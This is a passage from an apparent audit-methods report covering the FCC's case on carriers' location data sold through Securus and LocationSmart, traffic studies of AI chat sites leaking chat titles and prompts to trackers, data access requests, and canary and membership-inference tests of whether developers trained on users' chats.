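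Of the five parts of a data flow, Securus kept the sender, the subject and the type of information the same. It changed the condition from the customer's consent to an official's claim of authority, and it added a recipient Verizon knew nothing about.

### Why the matching could not catch it

Carriers approved a use once and then could not tell which use a particular request served. AT&T acknowledged that each unauthorised request from Securus arrived with a consent record identical to those for the approved service. T-Mobile gave each approved use an identification number, called a campaign ID, to track requests. Securus sent the hidden service's requests under the approved service's number, and T-Mobile told the FCC it had "no way" to separate them.

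Suppose a provider makes 90,000 genuine requests in a month, each with a genuine consent record. It also makes 10,000 requests for lookups it sells on the side. For each of these, its software copies a genuine consent record and changes the phone number and the time. The auditor's program then checks every request by searching for a consent record with the same number, the same reference and a slightly earlier time.

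| | Requests | Customer agreed | Consent record found | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved service | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Hidden service | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

The auditor reports a match rate of 100%, although one request in ten had no consent. Spot checks like Aegis's don't catch the forged records, because they draw from unmatched requests and here there are none. An honest provider that asks every customer but loses one consent record in 200 through faulty file transfers would have 500 unmatched requests out of 100,000. It would have to answer questions about them, and would look less careful than the forger.

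Running the match more often or on more records wouldn't have changed this. A trend check might have exposed the hidden service if it had grown quickly. But Verizon's review found that Securus had sent about as many requests as Aegis expected, that nothing new had turned up in its background check, and that it had used its approved profile throughout.

Customers could have contradicted a forged consent record, but the daily matching never involved them. In the invented example, an auditor could pick 30 of the 100,000 matched requests at random and ask those customers whether they had agreed. The chance of reaching at least one who hadn't is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The auditor would have to follow up the denials, because some people forget what they agreed to, but the test would still take little work.

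The random sample could easily miss rare misuse. An auditor could improve the odds of catching it by sampling each provider separately and taking more records from those with poor first-attempt match rates. For Securus, comparing lookups with phone calls would probably have provided better evidence. Each approved lookup should have accompanied a collect call from a prison to the same phone, and Verizon's network had to connect calls to its own customers. A lookup without such a call around the same time would have been suspicious, even with a good consent record. Verizon did not include this comparison among the checks it described to the FCC.

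### The reviews at AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile

The other three carriers relied on the same aggregators and on similar contracts, but they checked them differently.

AT&T said it checked every day that each request had a consent record. This was roughly what Aegis did for Verizon, and it had the same weakness. AT&T also conducted five reviews or audits of its location sharing between January 2016 and May 2019, and gave the FCC the results of two. One found numerous failures by both aggregators to meet AT&T's security requirements. The other found problems with the "completeness of subscriber consents" and with how long companies kept the records. AT&T said it had fixed all of these problems. It named the general topics of the other three reviews and withheld everything else about them, citing attorney-client privilege.

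Claiming privilege is lawful, and it doesn't imply that the reviews found anything bad. A company may get a franker report if its staff know that a regulator won't read it. But nobody outside AT&T can count those three reviews as evidence that its controls worked. The two reviews it disclosed found faults, which is some reason to take them seriously. Neither uncovered the hidden service, though.

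Sprint had the right to audit the aggregators once every 12 months, or at any time if it had good reason to suspect a breach, and could demand access to their premises and books. The FCC found no evidence that Sprint had used these rights before 2018. Sprint said that it carried out a legal review of both aggregators that year, but wouldn't say in which months and withheld the contents as privileged. It is therefore unclear whether Sprint examined the aggregators before the newspapers did.

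Of the carriers' cases, T-Mobile's gives the strongest reason to doubt a clean audit. T-Mobile carried out risk assessments of the aggregators in 2016 and 2018, and said both had found that the aggregators were "properly obtaining consent". The assessors did recommend improvements, including the questionnaire that T-Mobile later used to vet providers. T-Mobile also referred to periodic reviews of consent records but gave the FCC no results from them.

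Between the two assessments, T-Mobile learned of a case of misuse. Around July 2017 someone outside the company reported that a provider was using a disguised web address to sell phone tracking to bail bond firms and similar businesses. T-Mobile eventually identified the provider as LocateUrCell, which had approval only to help customers find their own lost phones. In September it gave LocationSmart 24 hours to provide a satisfactory explanation. It then learned that LocationSmart had already cut off LocateUrCell on 12 September for failing to produce records of consent.

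LocationSmart's request caught what routine monitoring had missed, but T-Mobile learned the result only because it asked. LocateUrCell had run both services on the same system under the same campaign ID, a technique Securus was also using. T-Mobile responded by seeking assurances from LocationSmart and reminding it of its duty to report violations. It might also have checked whether other providers could hide an unapproved use behind an approved one, as LocateUrCell had.

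| Carrier | Companies with access | Checks | Result given to the FCC | Days from first Securus report to closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 67 listed, 65 took part | Vetting, daily matching and reviews by Aegis | 99.95% matched after follow-up | 324 |
| AT&T | 88 | Daily check for consent records; five reviews | Two reviews found faults; three withheld | 323 |
| Sprint | 86 | Right to audit yearly | No evidence of use before 2018; later review withheld | 386 |
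| T-Mobile | 75 | Assessments in 2016 and 2018 | Aggregators "properly obtaining consent" | 275 |

### Who found the misuse

*The New York Times* reported on Securus and Hutcheson on 10 May 2018. Verizon says it learned of them from that report, and it ordered LocationSmart to cut off Securus and 3Cinteractive the next day.

The information had been available for about a year. A civil complaint filed against Hutcheson in May 2017 already dealt with people he had apparently tracked. That August, consumer advocates wrote to the FCC about the criminal case while the agency was considering a change in control of Securus, but the FCC also missed the significance of the case. It approved the change and said that the allegations belonged in an enforcement proceeding. Verizon says that the FCC did not tell it about the matter and, as far as Verizon knows, did not open a proceeding against Securus.

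Six days after the newspaper report, Robert Xiao, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, examined a page on LocationSmart's website where prospective customers could try the service. The page was supposed to ask a phone's owner for permission first. Spice (2018) reported for the university, in *CMU Student Discovers Website Leaking Locations of Phone Customers*, that Xiao bypassed this step in about 15 minutes. Xiao told CyberScoop that an unused tracking mode in the demonstration "did not properly validate that consent was received". Anyone with moderate technical skill could have entered a phone number and received a location without the owner being notified.

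The flaw let any visitor to LocationSmart's website get past its consent check. Xiao and Krebs tested it on five people who had agreed to take part. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that one result was within 100 yards of the person, three were between a fifth and a third of a mile off, and one was a mile and a half off. Verizon said it hadn't known that LocationSmart was using its customers' data for demonstrations, and told both aggregators to stop. The flaw was a more basic failure than the one at Securus, because the audit depended on LocationSmart both as one of the two companies responsible for supervising the providers and as one of the two that supplied Aegis with records.

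Joseph Cox of the online magazine *Motherboard* made the third discovery by paying a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone, a purchase he described on 8 January 2019. RCR Wireless' *FCC levies fines against carriers for LBS information misuse* also gives $300 as the bottom of the price range. The location had come through MicroBilt, a company that got T-Mobile's data through Zumigo. T-Mobile had approved MicroBilt in 2016 based on an application that didn't mention passing locations to anyone else. But *Motherboard* reported that companies were selling and reselling access within the bail bond industry with little or no oversight. T-Mobile found out when a *Motherboard* reporter contacted it on 3 January, and once again it couldn't tell the improper requests from the proper ones.

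Aegis's secret shoppers posed as customers to see whether a provider asked for consent, whereas Cox tried to buy the location of a phone whose location he was entitled to know. His test needed no access to any company's records, so forged records could not have defeated it. But it couldn't measure how common such sales were, and a failed purchase would have proved very little.

### How long the programmes continued

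Verizon told the aggregators on 12 June 2018 that it intended to end their access "as soon as possible". It ended most of that access on 30 November, 204 days after the newspaper report. Four roadside assistance companies kept theirs through LocationSmart until 30 March 2019, 324 days after the report. Verizon said it was the first major carrier to announce a shutdown and didn't want to leave drivers stranded in winter. That is a fair reason for treating the roadside companies differently, but it is less convincing for the many others that kept their access into the autumn.

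During those months Verizon admitted no new providers and had Aegis look for additional warning signs, such as several requests for one phone within 24 hours or an unusual rise in a provider's requests. The FCC saw no reason to think that these measures would have caught Securus, whose request volume had looked normal. It also did not accept a plan to close the programme as a safeguard while the programme was still running.

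AT&T announced in June 2018 that it would phase out the aggregators' access, except for services it considered publicly beneficial, such as fraud prevention. It had cut off 36 providers by the end of the year, but MicroBilt kept its access until 4 January 2019. Two days after the *Motherboard* article, AT&T promised to end the remaining services, "even those with clear consumer benefits", and did so on 29 March. T-Mobile waited until October 2018 to tell the aggregators that it wouldn't renew their contracts, and closed its programme the following February. Sprint's programme ran until the end of May 2019.

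In the meantime, Verizon built a better scheme called Direct Location Services. It texted customers to ask whether it could share their location with a particular provider, and released the location only if they replied yes. The reply came straight to Verizon, so a provider could no longer invent it, and an auditor could find requests made without consent by matching location requests to replies. However, a reply shows only that somebody holding the phone agreed, and it has no effect on what the provider does with the location afterwards, so the scheme wouldn't have stopped a company like MicroBilt from reselling it. It would have prevented what Securus did, because a person whom the police were secretly tracking would have received a text about it.

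Verizon ran this scheme alongside the old one and kept selling locations through the aggregators under the old rules. In April 2019 it told providers that it would close the new scheme too, by the end of July. It then assured the FCC that nobody could bypass its consent process any more, because it had ended all such access by third parties. That promise is easier to audit than the one it replaced, because any location that goes to an outside company through such a programme would break it, whether or not the customer agreed.

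There is little public evidence that the carriers have changed course since. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile now on hook for $92M customer location-based services fine* quotes T-Mobile as saying it had discontinued its programme "more than six years ago", which dates the statement to 2025 or later. This is the company's own account and covers only that programme, so an auditor would have to ask separately about other contracts under which location data might leave a carrier in 2026. Much of the demand has moved elsewhere. Navigation and many other apps get a position from the phone's own GPS receiver rather than from the carrier's location records.

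### Whether Securus was an outlier

Verizon argued to the FCC in 2020, and again in its court brief, that its "safeguards worked". The programme ran for about a decade and handled hundreds of millions of requests from more than 60 companies. Verizon argues that the FCC identified only one provider that broke the rules and 11 customers whose locations that provider obtained. It says that catching these cases would have taken a perfect system or a very lucky one, while the law requires only reasonable measures. Verizon adds that the FCC can hardly have thought the flaw so glaring, since the agency knew about Securus in 2017 and did nothing.

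The FCC agreed that the rule requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. But it said Verizon's measures had missed the problem it did have, so the absence of other known cases didn't prove that they were effective. Securus's hidden service collected legal documents in place of consent, and the FCC saw a central flaw in a consent-monitoring system that was "incapable of detecting its opposite." Verizon had cited its compliance with guidelines from CTIA, the wireless industry's association. The FCC replied that these covered how providers should ask for consent but didn't advise carriers on how to make sure providers did so.

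Verizon is right that no affordable random sample would probably have found a handful of customers among hundreds of millions of requests, and an auditor shouldn't be blamed for missing something that rare. But rarity doesn't explain why the matching failed, because, as the invented example shows, it would have missed 10,000 forged records as completely as 11. For the same reason, the 99.95% figure is evidence that providers kept records, but almost no evidence that the records were true. The broader search that Verizon made after the scandal, which it says found no other offender, is stronger evidence, though the FCC complained that Verizon had given no details of its scope.

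The number of affected customers is uncertain too. The FCC counted at least 20 Verizon customers in the Justice Department's evidence about Hutcheson, while Verizon says its own data show successful requests for only 11 of the people he searched for. Both figures cover only this one sheriff's searches. Verizon says there is no evidence that other officials used Securus to locate its customers under a warrant or other legal authority, and suggests that they would have used its normal police procedure instead. The FCC found no sign that Verizon had checked for abuse by Securus's other users, and concluded in 2020 that Verizon still didn't know how many customers Securus had located without their consent.

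## Testing from outside where a conversation goes

Robert Xiao exposed failures in the trade in phone location data by testing a public web page, and Joseph Cox did so by buying a phone's location. Neither saw any consent records. An auditor can also work from outside when an AI developer won't cooperate. The user's phone or laptop is the natural place to start, because every message has to leave it.

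### Recording what leaves the device

A chat page usually contains code from outside companies that count visits, place advertisements or provide customer support. When the user sends a message, the browser contacts the developer's servers, but this code can make the browser send data to those companies too. The browser encrypts each request, so someone watching the network can see which server it contacted but not what it sent.

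The auditor controls the browser, though, and can read the requests there before they are encrypted. Chrome's developer tools record them. On a phone, the auditor routes the traffic through a computer running a program such as mitmproxy, and installs that program's certificate on the phone so that apps accept the program in place of the real server. The program decrypts each request, keeps a copy, encrypts it again and forwards it. Some apps reject unfamiliar certificates, and the auditor may then have to modify the app while it is running.

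*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 540 outgoing requests per prompt on general-purpose chat sites, 118 of them to known trackers. To find the requests that matter in a recording this large, the auditor marks the data in advance by opening an account under a name and email address used nowhere else, noting every setting, and sending a fixed prompt. The auditor then searches the recording for the name, the address, the prompt and the title that the site gave the chat.

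An auditor has to search for more than plain text, because many trackers send a hash of an email address, a code computed from it that is always the same for the same address. Two companies that hold the same hash can tell they are dealing with the same person without exchanging the address. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, therefore searched for each marker in compressed and encoded forms and under eleven hash functions. The auditor also has to find out who owns each receiving domain, because the owner isn't always obvious from names like clarity.ms (Microsoft) and doubleclick.net (Google).

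To find out whether a user's choices affect what a service sends, an auditor needs to compare at least two recordings of its traffic that differ in one respect. In *DIFFAUDIT*, Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues (2024) developed a method based on such comparisons and applied it to six services that both children and adults use: Duolingo, Minecraft, Quizlet, Roblox, TikTok and YouTube. For each service they created accounts for a child, an adolescent and an adult. They recorded the traffic while creating each account, while using the service logged in, and while using it logged out, before they had given an age or agreed to anything. They did this by hand because the services show different features to users of different ages.

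Figueira and colleagues defined a data flow as a type of data and a destination, which leaves out the condition under which the data moves. They accounted for that condition by comparing flows before and after the user agreed to the privacy policy. If a service sends the same identifier to the same advertising company both times, the agreement isn't controlling that flow. They found that all six services collected identifiers and personal information from logged-out users, and five shared them with advertising or tracking companies. The services also treated young users' data much like adults'. Five of the six handled data in ways they hadn't disclosed in their policies.

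An auditor of a chat service can vary the cookie choice, the subscription or the temporary-chat setting in the same way. This method is poorly suited to testing the training opt-out, because the message travels to the developer's servers whether the setting is on or off. Recordings made with it on and off could look identical whether or not the developer honors the opt-out.

### What chat sites sent to trackers

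Several groups recorded traffic from AI chat services in 2026. Jazlan and colleagues sent one prompt, "pregnancy test near me", to 20 popular sites. Bekos and colleagues tested 42 services, including 17 for education, health or legal questions, and returned to earlier chats as a real user would. In May, researchers at the IMDEA Networks institute in Madrid published LeakyLM, a preliminary web report on four services. A follow-up, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), covered nine services and added Android apps.

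| Study | Sample | Conditions | What reached outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 sites | One prompt, in normal and private chats | Some data from 17 sites; chat links or identifiers from 15; conversation text from 3 |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 services | Eastern US, May 2026, cookies accepted | Chat titles from 21; full prompts from 9 |
| LeakyLM | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Perplexity | Several cookie choices and account tiers | Chat links from all 4 |
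| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 sites, 8 Android apps | Several cookie choices, account tiers and sharing settings | Chat links, titles, prompts or screenshots from 6 sites and 3 apps |

The disclosures in these counts vary widely in seriousness. The 17 sites in the first row include Mistral's, which sent the user's name and email address to a customer-support company but no text, link or identifier from the chat. The three that sent conversation text (ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt) used Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" tool that records what appears on a page, including the questions and answers in a chat, so that the site's owner can watch how people use it. Clarity received the pregnancy prompt word for word, along with readable parts of the replies.

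Chat titles leaked because analytics and advertising code reads page titles by default. Most services write a short title for each conversation, and many also use it as the title of the web page. A page title on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes", but on these chat sites it summarizes what the user asked. Bekos and colleagues established this with a modified browser that logs every operation a page's code performs, so they could see which script read the title just before sending it. You.com was worse because it put the prompt itself in the page's address.

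Bekos and colleagues examined nine sites step by step. Six leaked a prompt or title as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked a title when the user opened an earlier chat, so a test that stopped after sending one prompt would have missed the leaks on the other three.

A chat title is more revealing if the recipient knows whose it is. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in plain or hashed form, and for eight of them the same company received both. All eight specialised services that leaked a conversation also sent the address. One of them, AI Lawyer, put the chat title and the email address in the same request to Meta and ByteDance.

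A chat link is harder to judge because it exposes the conversation only if the recipient can open it. IMDEA's researchers found that Claude's customer-support tool, supplied by Intercom, received the user's email address and the address of the open chat regardless of the user's cookie choices. But only the owner could open an unshared Claude or ChatGPT chat. By default, anyone with the link could open a Grok chat, and Grok always sent the links to Google and also sent them to Meta and TikTok if the user accepted cookies. In *LeakyLM*, a post named after the report, the blogger ndurner objected that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have given a tracker the conversation itself. That seems right, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence of trackers reading any conversations.

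Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that 80.8% of the third-party services Oliveira and colleagues observed stayed active after the user rejected non-essential cookies. Some of those services may have been essential, so the figure isn't a count of violations.

Browser extensions are another route. In *Big Help or Big Brother*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions and can access the pages a user visits. According to Jazlan and colleagues' summary, the assistants shared page content, prompts and identifiers with trackers.

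The studies also show that a negative result in one setting is weak evidence about another. IMDEA's researchers, testing from Spain, saw no ChatGPT traffic to Meta, although OpenAI had configured the site to allow it. Bekos and colleagues, testing from the eastern United States in May, recorded ChatGPT sending chat titles to Meta. The difference could come from the country, the date or the type of account. Findings on private chats conflict too. Jazlan and colleagues tested private modes on seven services and found no content or identity reaching third parties, while IMDEA's researchers warned that using such a mode made no difference. Jazlan's team started recording only after switching private mode on, and sent one prompt, so an auditor would want to repeat the test over a longer session before reassuring users.

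### Comparing the recordings with the policies

All 20 developers in Jazlan and colleagues' sample said in their privacy policies that they might use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight described the recipients only by category. ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt named some recipients but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving conversation text. A partial list can mislead readers more than a vague description because it looks complete. Anthropic and OpenRouter listed a broad set of the outside companies on their sites and described what data they shared.

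Bekos and colleagues found that several companies promised not to sell or share data for targeted advertising, yet advertising trackers on their sites collected chat titles. They suspect that the companies hadn't fully accounted for what the trackers collect by default. That is plausible and would explain an inaccurate policy without any intent to deceive, but the trackers still collected the data.

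Even a good recording may not show whether a company broke its promise. OpenAI promises not to share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. The May recordings of titles going to Meta come close to contradicting this, but a title is only a summary of a conversation, and Meta is an advertising company rather than an advertiser. The auditor would also need the wording of the promise that was in force in May.

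Some companies responded by changing their sites. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker by 3 April 2026, days after users sued it over the tracking. Before Bekos and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers the team had observed, though xAI hadn't replied to IMDEA's researchers when they published LeakyLM. TheLawGPT fixed its configuration after Bekos and colleagues wrote to it. Four other companies passed the report to the relevant staff, and two acknowledged receiving it. An auditor can check such a repair by recording the traffic again, but removing a tracker doesn't retrieve the titles already sent.

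Recorded traffic also appears in a court complaint against OpenAI, which PPC Land reported on. The complaint reproduces a network request to Meta from 28 April 2026 that contains a chat title, "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", and a cookie identifying the user's Facebook account. This evidence comes from one side of the case, but Bekos and colleagues independently recorded the same kind of data flow.

### Location data that leaves through apps

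Outside testing also works for location if the location comes from the phone. In *Developers*, Cohen and Budington (2026) reported an investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF looked at advertising software development kits (SDKs), packages of code that developers add to their apps to show ads. On Android, an SDK has the same access to location as the app that contains it. EFF read the public documentation of dozens of SDKs and highlighted four that collect location by default whenever the app has permission: InMobi, BidMachine, Verve's HyBid and Huawei's Petal Ads.

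EFF then recorded the traffic of two apps that contained BidMachine's code, QR Scanner (more than 50 million downloads) and GPS Speedometer (more than 10 million). Both sent precise coordinates to a BidMachine domain, although BidMachine's documentation listed precise location as "not collected". That claim was specific enough that one recorded request could refute it. After EFF asked for comment, BidMachine corrected the documentation but kept the default. It pointed out that it can't get a location unless the user has given the app permission. But neither app told its users that an advertising company would receive their location, and neither app's Google Play entry listed location among the data it might share.

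Verve's reply was easier to check. Verve said it made locations less precise before processing them, and EFF confirmed from the public code that the SDK rounds coordinates to two decimal places.

The carriers sold a different kind of location data. An app uses the phone's own location service, which can be accurate to about 10 feet, and the user can refuse permission. A carrier's estimate from its cell sites is less precise, and the customer can't opt out. The estimate also goes from the carrier's systems to the aggregators, where the auditor can't record it, so a recording made on the phone of one of Sheriff Hutcheson's targets would have contained no sign of the lookup.

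### Asking for one's own data

A user can also ask the company directly about their data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and an explanation of why it uses the data, how long it will keep it and who receives it. The company must normally respond within a month. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that people who ask who received their data are generally entitled to the recipients' names. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also gives people a right to their data, but it lets companies describe the recipients by category.

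Carriers can give customers extensive records of their own data. Malte Spitz, a German politician, obtained six months of his phone records from Deutsche Telekom and published them in 2011. The table had more than 35,000 rows and was detailed enough to retrace his movements. In the United States, the law that protects CPNI requires a carrier to release it to the customer on written request, but that provision doesn't require the carrier to list everyone else who received it.

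Such a list might have exposed Securus. If one of Hutcheson's targets had asked Verizon for every lookup of his phone and received an entry recording that Securus had located him with his consent, he would have known that the entry was false.

AI developers' export tools mainly return chat history and account details, which the user has already seen. An auditor should request by name the records a user can't see: copies held by reviewers, scores from safety checks, and anything selected for training. The auditor should also ask whether the developer searched each system or only the one behind the export button. The developer may answer that it can't identify a user's messages in de-identified training data, which could be true but leaves the claim about training untested.

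The auditor can make the request more demanding by preparing the account first, for example by creating 20 chats, deleting five and waiting longer than the promised 30 days before requesting all the account's data. If the response includes a deleted chat, the developer has missed its deletion deadline, unless one of its stated exceptions applies. If it includes none, the auditor knows only that whoever answered the request didn't find the deleted chats or didn't send them.

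A traffic recording offers another way to check the developer's answer about recipients. If the recording shows the user's email address going to Intercom and the answer leaves Intercom out, the answer is incomplete. If the two agree, the auditor still has to trust the developer about everything the recording doesn't cover. The answer is still more useful than a privacy policy, because it concerns one person's data on a known date and the developer can't easily reinterpret it later.

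### Planting addresses and links

The auditor can also wait for the data to turn up elsewhere. Each test account gets its own email address on a mail server the auditor controls, with a long random name that nobody would guess. If an unrelated company writes to that address, the auditor knows which account's address got out, but not whether the developer sold it, passed it to a supplier or lost it in a breach.

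Links can do the same for the text of a conversation. The auditor puts a unique web address in a chat and watches the server it points to. A visit means a person or a program has read the address and opened it. Often the program will be the assistant itself, fetching the page to answer, so the auditor should turn off web access where possible and record the time and origin of every visit. A request from the developer's network two seconds after the message isn't surprising, but one from an unrelated network three weeks later needs an explanation. Using different links in a normal chat, a deleted chat and an uploaded file would help show which copy someone had read.

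This could address the question LeakyLM left open about Grok. If an auditor placed such a link in a publicly accessible chat and a tracking company's software opened the chat and followed the link, the visit would appear in the auditor's log.

If no one visits the planted links, that is only weak evidence that no one read the messages, because most readers don't click. Suppose a developer's reviewers read all 100 planted messages and open an average of one link in 50. The chance that the auditor sees no visits is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If they open one in 500, the chance is about 82%. A lack of visits is no evidence about training, because software that copies conversations into a training set may never open a link. Planted text can help detect training only if the auditor looks for it in the finished model. Researchers call text planted for this purpose a canary.

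### What happens after the first transfer

None of these methods lets the auditor observe anything on the developer's servers. A recording covers only the first transfer from the user's device. A planted link reveals a later reader only if that reader opens it, and a reply to a data request is the company's own account.

Some developers already route outside companies' tools through their own domains. Jazlan and colleagues found Microsoft Copilot sending Clarity data to a Microsoft Copilot address, and ChatGPT sending data to chatgpt.com with fields used by two analytics companies. A count of outside domains would miss both. IMDEA's researchers found that Claude's website loaded a configuration file indicating that Anthropic's servers would forward user events to eleven advertising and analytics services if the user accepted cookies. They couldn't observe whether the servers did so.

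OpenAI's advertising cookie is also difficult to test fully from outside. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) describes an investigation that found the cookie could be sent with data about a person's activity on advertisers' websites. The cookie appeared designed to link that activity to a ChatGPT account, but the investigators did not observe the final match, which would happen on a server.

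A perfect recording would have shown the Copenhagen biologists' unpublished work going to Anthropic, as they intended, but not whether anyone there read it or trained a model on it.

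## Testing a model for traces of a user's data

Outsiders can't watch a training run, but they can usually query the resulting model. If the developer trained it on someone's conversations, it may predict them slightly better as a result. An auditor can test for this without the developer's help, even months after the messages left the user's device.

### The trace that training leaves

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next and adjusts the model to make that token more likely. This lowers the model's loss on the text, the standard measure of how badly it predicts. For a text of T tokens,

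loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained to sort records into categories. They found that such models can be vulnerable to it. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, so anyone who learned that a person's record was in it also learned that the person had been in hospital.

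The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text. The auditor sets a threshold and rejects the null hypothesis if the model's loss on the text falls below it. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the developer did not use the text, and the test's power is the probability of rejecting it when the developer did. With a lower threshold, the auditor is less likely to wrongly implicate an honest developer but more likely to miss cases where a developer used the text.

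A single document leaves a small trace in a model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this trace on OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and training recipe. They built 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. Then they repeated a late training stage of 50 billion tokens in its original order, with the chosen documents swapped in. For comparison, they used the model from the institute's own run, which had the same data apart from the swaps and so was not trained on the chosen documents.

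In 4,832 of the pairs, both documents were new to the model and the researchers inserted one of them once. The model's loss fell more on the inserted document than on its partner in 85.4% of these pairs. The average difference across all the pairs was 0.0221, enough to raise a token's probability from 10% to about 10.2%. This effect is clear across thousands of pairs, but individual documents vary by more than that for other reasons. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the researchers caught 3.8% of the inserted ones, or 8.8% with a score that allowed for the noise in each document. Both results relied on an almost perfect comparison model, which no outside auditor of a commercial service has. Without a comparison model, none of their methods caught more than 1.6% of the inserted documents.

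Posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, were easier to catch. With a threshold set specially for them, the researchers caught 52%. Pooling texts also helped. With the comparison model, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a false positive rate of 5%. An auditor can therefore test more reliably whether a developer used a body of chats than whether it used one particular chat.

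### The missing comparison

To state a false positive rate, the auditor has to know how the model would have scored the text if the developer hadn't trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't find this out for a commercial model, because they would have to train it again without the text and have neither the data nor the money to do so.

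The usual substitute is to compare the suspect text with text the model certainly never saw, such as articles published after its training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, and the model may predict them worse for that reason alone. An auditor can reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date. That limits the test to a narrow period, and the model may not have seen even the earlier texts if the developer collected that source months before the cutoff.

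Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing a published text with unpublished drafts can make an innocent developer look guilty, even when the drafts are by the same author on the same subject. Publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries about him.

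Banaei and colleagues measured an error of this kind. Papers from the arXiv preprint server that they had not inserted still gained 0.0421, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers, while inserting a paper added only 0.0232 on average. When the researchers compared 13 uninserted arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Collecting more papers wouldn't have fixed this, since they all shared the bias. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how a company could use such errors in court. The company would run the auditor's test on similar texts it had never used and show the judge that the test flagged those too.

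A dispute in September 2026 shows how little a similarity between a model's output and a user's work can establish about whether the developer used that user's data. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, while two mathematicians who used its products, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, were working on closely related results. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to theirs, though its solution to a related problem used a totally different one. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company also said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Smithsonian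 Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI gave *The New York Times* a more strongly worded statement the next evening. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

To resolve this, the auditor needs text that the model could have learned only from the user's chats. Testing whether the model knows the pair's method wouldn't be enough, because a model could reach the same method from the published literature, just as Claude could have found the Copenhagen biologists' repeats from public DNA data.

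### Ranking a canary

Random text has this property. Suppose an auditor generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and enters it in a chat on an account that has opted out of training. The auditor keeps the other 999 offline. When the developer releases a model trained after that date, the auditor computes the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest loss to highest.

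If the developer kept the planted string out of training, nothing connects the model to the draw, and any of the 1,000 strings could equally well have been the planted one. The chance that the planted string comes first is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally, with N strings,

P(the planted string is among the k lowest, if the developer did not use it) ≤ k/N.

If the model was not trained on the planted string, the string has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. Zhang and colleagues recommend this test because the auditor can calculate its false positive rate without retraining anything or knowing what else the developer collected. The rate holds even if the model predicts some strings more easily than others. One string may contain a common abbreviation and rank first in every model, but the auditor had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of planting it.

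The 1 in 1,000 figure is the probability that the string would rank first if the developer had not used it, not the probability that the developer is innocent. An auditor who ran the test on 1,000 honest developers should expect to accuse one of them.

The calculation also depends on how the auditor handles the strings. Before planting anything, the auditor should publish a hash of the full list and of the draw, so that nobody can claim the auditor chose the string after seeing the results. Testing a model sends all 1,000 strings to the developer, so each later model needs a new list. The auditor should run the test from a different account, with web search and memory features off, because an assistant that looks up the user's old chats can repeat a string without having been trained on it.

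OpenAI promises in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that new conversations will not be used for training once a user has opted out, so the auditor has to start the chat after changing the setting. There is an exception for feedback, however, which covers the entire conversation if the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) criticises this exception at both OpenAI and Anthropic because it overrides a choice the user has already made. Rating a reply would therefore invalidate the auditor's test. A safety flag on an Anthropic account would too, since Anthropic also lists flagged chats among its possible training data.

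### When the service gives no probabilities

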